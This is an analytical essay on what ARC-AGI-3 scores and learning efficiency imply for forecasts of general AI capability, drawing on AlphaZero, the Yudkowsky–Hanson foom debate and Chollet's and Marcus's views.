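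The defender can reply that Astra's priors are unknown, since its training text may include the code and descriptions of thousands of puzzle games. This objection is sound, but it also applies to the test itself. If move counts cannot show learning efficiency when the priors are unknown, ARC Prize has not yet made the formal comparison between people and machines that it hoped for.

The same objection has less force against low scores. Suppose a model knows far more about games than any participant did and still needs ten times as many moves. Extra knowledge cannot explain why it did worse, so its failure is good evidence of inefficient learning. A high score could come from either knowledge or efficient learning, so it is consistent to take failure on this test more seriously than success.

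But a low score shows inefficient learning only if the harness didn't cause it. Without the adapter, Astra would have scored 62.7% and counted as a failure under Donkers's rule, although the same weights could learn nearly every game when the software let the model keep its reasoning. Some of the low scores from earlier in the year may also have been due more to limited memory between turns than to inefficient learning.

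### New tests

ARC Prize is preparing further versions. Whether this fairly refines the test or moves the goalposts depends partly on when it was decided. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC AGI v3* (2026) reports on launch day, when no model had reached 1%, that work on a fourth version had begun and a fifth was planned, so the plans predate Astra's result. The definition has also stayed the same since 2019, and Kamradt calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" rather than dismissing it, as critics do in the AI effect.

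The foundation's stopping rule is harder to defend. According to TBPN Digest, it thinks the field can declare AGI when nobody can find any more gaps between people and machines. But it looks for gaps in only one direction, since every version of its test consists of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. If a test instead consisted of tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people, people would never pass. A system with different strengths might learn most things faster than people do and still fail some tasks that people find easy. Under the foundation's rule, such a system may not count as AGI simply because test designers keep finding those tasks.

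A better use of a new version is to test existing models on it before their developers can respond. ARC-AGI-3 did this in March 2026, and the 0.5% result was informative because nobody had prepared for those games. GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon now score 99% or more. If they also learned a quite different kind of task about as efficiently as people on the day it came out, special preparation would be a poor explanation, and someone who holds the efficiency reading should accept that these models also learn well outside puzzle games. If they scored only a few per cent in a harness that let them keep their reasoning, their autumn 2026 scores would look more like skill at one family of games.

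## What the two readings imply for forecasts of general capability

Forecasters can leave open what "intelligence" means, but they still have to decide what game results suggest about when, if ever, AI systems will have general capability. A system with general capability could do most of the mental work people do, including work nobody prepared it for. Some people expect progress to stall outside games because practice there is expensive. Others expect developers to produce skills one field at a time until few gaps remain, or expect AI systems to need less and less practice.

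### The price of practice

The case for a stall has four premises.

1. Game-trained systems needed enormous amounts of practice, and small changes to a game often defeated them.
2. They got this practice from simulators, which produce it cheaply and score it exactly.
3. Most valuable work has no such simulator.
4. Future systems will need about as much practice as these did.

If all four hold, superhuman game play says little about general capability.

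In 2019, Chollet considered it impractical to collect examples of nearly every situation a driverless car might meet, and he knew of no use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, a lead developer of AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, broadly agree with him about that period. They list successes beyond board games, including solving a Rubik's cube and cooling data centres, but say that such agents "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended ones.

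A rough calculation shows where people can disagree. Suppose that a system needs *N* attempts to learn a task, that each attempt costs *c*, and that the skill is worth *V* a year. Suppose also that the task changes *k* times a year, and that the system has to learn it from scratch each time, as AlphaZero did for each version of chess. Training is worthwhile only if

*N* · *c* · *k* < *V*

If *N* is 44 million games, as it was for AlphaZero, one round of training costs $44,000 at a tenth of a cent per attempt and $440 million at $10 per attempt. If the task changes four times a year, training at $10 per attempt costs $1.76 billion a year. The case for a stall assumes that *N* stays high and that *c*, the cost per attempt, is high for most work. Brittleness raises *k*, the number of times a year the system must retrain, because a brittle system has to relearn a task after changes that a person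 would hardly notice.

### One field at a time

Wide capability might not require efficient learning. In the June 2024 podcast interview *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, Patel asked Chollet to imagine that developers record the screens of all remote workers and train a model on the recordings. The model would then take over their jobs and produce trillions of dollars' worth of work. Patel asked what good intelligence is if brute force can do everything that supposedly requires it.

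This argument assumes that developers can produce skill at any task they can describe or record well enough, that most valuable work consists of such tasks, and that someone can afford to train for them all. It doesn't depend on the performance reading, because someone who denies that the resulting system is intelligent can still expect it to do most jobs.

Chollet granted the first assumption. "With memorization you can automate almost anything as long as it's a static distribution," he told Patel, meaning as long as the work doesn't change. He also accepted that companies could automate many jobs this way. But he thought programming, for one, involves constant novelty, and that people would notice on the first day if a language model replaced a programmer.

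His other example was a self-driving car from the San Francisco Bay Area, which he said would fail in New York or London without further training. The example supports his view of the car's intelligence but is weaker evidence about its usefulness. A company that can afford to train a car for one city may be able to afford the next. After training in twenty cities, the car would carry passengers in all of them, even if it were no better at handling an unfamiliar one.

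AlphaProof, a later program from Google DeepMind, applies AlphaZero's method to mathematics. It writes proofs in a formal language, so a computer can check every step. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with the proof system. It became the first program to achieve a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes it as a combination of AlphaZero's learning algorithm and a pretrained language model.

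AlphaZero's method therefore has the kind of use outside board games that Chollet could not find in 2019. But AlphaProof needed human proofs, a language model and a formal system that people had already developed, whereas AlphaZero learned chess without any human games. The formal system also made practice easy and its results certain, as the rules do in chess. AlphaProof is strong evidence that *c* is low for some valuable work outside games, but it doesn't show that the method works where *c* is high.

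### How much people have to build in

Building skill field by field will be slow if each field needs its own design. Two writers disagreed about this soon after DeepMind's Go results, though they were discussing nearly the same programs.

*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) emphasises that AlphaGo Zero needed only three days of self-play to reach a superhuman level, with a simpler design than its predecessor and no human games. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, had long argued with the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI system could rapidly outgrow all others, a possibility they called "foom". According to Yudkowsky, Hanson expected AI to depend on knowledge accumulated in each field and on specialised components from many companies, which would prevent rapid gains across many fields at once.

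AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Yudkowsky took this as support for his earlier remark that "human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". He also pointed out that Go programs had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond human play in two years, without any program redesigning itself.

He conceded that Go is a closed system. He suggested that a defender of Hanson's view might say the wider world contains many facts that are hard to learn however fast a machine thinks. The defender could also point out that software has long had simple, general tools, such as sorting and linear regression, that outperform people at particular tasks in many fields. People still solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools. AlphaGo Zero added a powerful tool to the collection, but its success can't show how many more tools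 general capability would require.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), objected to DeepMind's claim that its Go program had started from a blank slate. He treats cognition as a product of experience and of built-in algorithms, knowledge, and ways of representing information. DeepMind's engineers had supplied the rules, the layout of the board, the tree search, and network layers that recognise a pattern wherever it appears. For Go, they also used the fact that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent to the original, which isn't true of chess. Marcus took the result as evidence of "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

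He concluded that the method would probably work for other two-player games without chance or hidden information, but less well for tasks that differed more from these. He thought language might need built-in mechanisms for handling sentence structure, and social tasks might need some understanding of other minds.

Yudkowsky and Marcus can both be right about the programs. The designers of AlphaGo Zero gave it far less knowledge about Go than a human expert has, and what they did give it was well suited to board games. Yudkowsky and Marcus disagree about how much designers would have to add for other fields, and later systems provide some evidence on this.

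Later systems overcame some of the limits that Marcus listed in 2018. AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a new game, but its successor MuZero learned how games work by playing them. DeepMind had not shown that the Go method worked on Atari, but a descendant of that method, EfficientZero V2, handled both Atari and simulated robots. Language models went further, since one model can attempt thousands of tasks with the same weights and no special machinery for each.

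*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* grades the two men's predictions and sides with Yudkowsky about Cyc, a large store of hand-coded knowledge. Modern AI systems don't need to import anything from it. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which discarded human knowledge, language models absorbed it from text. Their success therefore supports Yudkowsky on general methods and, to some extent, Hanson on the value of accumulated knowledge.

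Marcus (2026) also claims some vindication in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, because he had campaigned for nearly a decade for systems that build symbolic models of the world, and Astra built such models in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The result supports his view that these models are useful. It would support his case for innateness only if engineers had built in the ability to make them, and he complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works. If ordinary training produced the ability, designers may have less to add for each new field than he expected.

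### Practice from real life

Silver and Sutton think that agents can overcome the lack of simulators by learning from the consequences of their actions in the world. An agent could pursue goals over months or years, with rewards such as a user's resting heart rate or a pupil's exam results. If a user asked to learn Spanish, the system would choose suitable results to optimise and adjust them if the user became dissatisfied. Silver and Sutton believe that current technology, with the right algorithms, is already a sufficient foundation for such agents.

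How well this works probably depends on how quickly results arrive. A sleep assistant with a million users would record a million nights of sleep a day, and would match AlphaZero's 44 million games in 44 days. A tutor with a million pupils who each take two exams a year would need 22 years to collect as many results. More pupils would shorten this, but AlphaZero improved in stages, with each new version generating better games for the next to learn from. If each stage takes half a year, ten stages take five years however many pupils there are.

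A health assistant also can't learn by making the same mistake thousands of times, as AlphaZero could with a terrible opening, because its mistakes could hurt its users. Silver and Sutton propose that an agent learn a model of the world and use it to predict the effects of its actions before it acts, which could replace much of the risky practice. SimPLe did something similar for Atari, but its simulator was reliable only over short stretches, and prediction errors could matter much more when they concern a person's health than in an Atari game.

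Silver's own company may provide a test. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* says that the company trains agents by reinforcement learning alone, with no pretraining and no human data. Sequoia is an investor, so its enthusiasm is not evidence that the approach works. If an agent of this kind became good at open-ended work outside a simulator, the case for a stall would be much weaker. AlphaProof could not settle this because it had help from human proofs and could practice easily.

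### Learners that need less practice

The case for a stall also assumes that *N* will remain high, but in Atari it fell. In 2021, six years after DQN appeared, EfficientZero matched DQN's average performance with one five-hundredth of the data.

If this rate had continued, agents in 2026 would have needed less than a minute of play. But the agents in the two-hour test still use the full two hours, and several agents from 2025 and 2026 have lower median scores than EfficientZero had in 2021. Past improvement shows that *N* can fall a long way, but it does not reliably predict how fast *N* will fall next.

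Language models may reduce *N* differently, by learning things in pretraining that make new tasks easier. In the 2024 interview, Patel gave the example of Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after reading a grammar book and a dictionary. Chollet replied that the model had probably reused patterns from its training data. But he agreed that larger models learn from fewer examples because they have more reusable building blocks, if the new material resembles something they already know.

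So both men expected *N* to fall for fairly familiar tasks but disagreed about unfamiliar ones. The best ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% in March 2026 to as much as 99.9% in September, which is evidence for Patel's side, at least for short puzzle games.

For a forecast, whether the models learned efficiently or already knew a great deal matters less than how many future tasks their earlier experience will help with. A worker who picks up a new job in a day because of earlier experience is just as useful to an employer as one who does it through exceptional talent. But if the models' experience came from practice on puzzle games, it may help with very few future tasks.

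### How Chollet's forecasts have fared

In the 2024 interview, Chollet doubted that a language model would solve 80% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles within a year. The best score is now 98.5%. He said such a result would "quite possibly" mean that language models were on track for AGI, but only if nobody had trained them on material designed to anticipate the test. ARC Prize suspects that developers did train models on similar puzzles, so it is unclear whether anyone has met his condition.

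He also predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years. This can't be judged until 2029, and even then it will be a poor test of his view of language models, because cheaper software could increase demand for engineers even if models handled novel problems well.

Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". Later progress doesn't clearly contradict this, because much of it came from training models to reason and giving them time to do so. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* reports a March 2025 survey of 475 experts by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Their view is also hard to test against later progress without knowing whether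 they counted long reasoning and new kinds of harness as current approaches.

Chollet said in advance what would change his mind. In 2024 he wanted to see many cases of a model adapting to tasks unlike anything in its training data. When the top models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, he said a rapid rise would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After Astra's result, he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier, as Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports.

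The person who proposed measuring intelligence by learning efficiency changed his forecast but kept his definition, so the efficiency reading doesn't commit anyone to long timelines. Forecasters who accept it would watch how fast systems learn new tasks, and in 2026 that measure improved faster than he had predicted.

### Novelty tests and practical work

Low scores on unfamiliar games have so far been a poor guide to how well models do real jobs. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, calls the newest models fantastic at coding and long computer tasks, and mentions OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model by itself. Yet Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness was probably part of the reason, but it would have been wrong to infer from that score that Sol had little practical use.

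The comparison between Sol and its successor, Astra, is harder to interpret. ARC Prize scored Astra about 55 percentage points higher than Sol on the same Standard harness. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that Astra also scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests software development and related work, compared with Sol's 37.3%. We would expect both scores to rise if learning new games and doing practical work drew on the same ability.

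But Claude Fable 5.1 was close behind on Terminal-Bench, with 55.8%. Sol and Astra tie on Artificial Analysis's broad index, and Pixel Magazine reports that Fable is five points ahead of both. Astra leads Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The large gain on novel games therefore came with a large gain on some practical measures and no gain on others.

Two models from one company can't settle this, because OpenAI may have improved Astra's coding and its game play separately. A result on GDPval, a test of economically valuable work, would be another useful comparison, but the news site EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had not given one for Astra.

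A better study would use many models and real tasks that arose after their release. Researchers would first predict each model's success on these tasks from its scores on ordinary coding and knowledge tests, then add its score on a novelty test and see whether the predictions improved. If Chollet is right about what novelty tests measure, the predictions should improve most for the least familiar tasks.

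### Matching the measurement to the forecast

| Measurement | What it helps to forecast | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Skill score | Performance at the same task under the same conditions | Cost of learning anything else |
| Learning curve | Cost of adding another task | Prior knowledge that won't help with later tasks |
| Performance after a rule change | Reliability when conditions shift | Changes nobody tested |
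| Breadth | Share of existing work a system can attempt | Separate preparation for each task |

A high skill score should raise a forecast of a system's usefulness if the work it will do changes little and resembles the test. Chess players benefit from a strong chess engine whether or not it can learn anything else. Breadth of skill matters more for forecasting how much of the economy AI could affect, even if developers achieved that breadth by training for one task after another.

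A model may also need only skill, not learning efficiency, to be dangerous. ASCII.jp reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cyber capability, and that OpenAI classified the model as having reached its "Critical" level in that area. Developers can cheaply train models to hack on their own computers and can usually tell whether an attack worked, so even someone who accepts the whole case for a stall should expect rapid progress in hacking. Brittleness reduces the danger only partly, because an attacker who can try a hundred targets may need to succeed against only one.

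For forecasts about autonomy in unfamiliar settings, a system's learning curve and its performance after unexpected changes matter more than its best score. A system that runs a business for a year, for example, has to cope with new problems, unclear goals and results that take months to arrive, and one bad mistake can undo many good decisions. ARC-AGI-3 tests only some of these difficulties, because its games are short and give clear signs of success.

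Marcus expects Astra to struggle often with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best on tasks whose answers can be checked. This prediction is more specific than his warnings about AlphaZero, and companies will be able to test it as they give models longer and less well-defined jobs. If models can do those jobs without separate training for each one, the high cost of practice outside simulators will no longer be a good reason to expect progress to stall.
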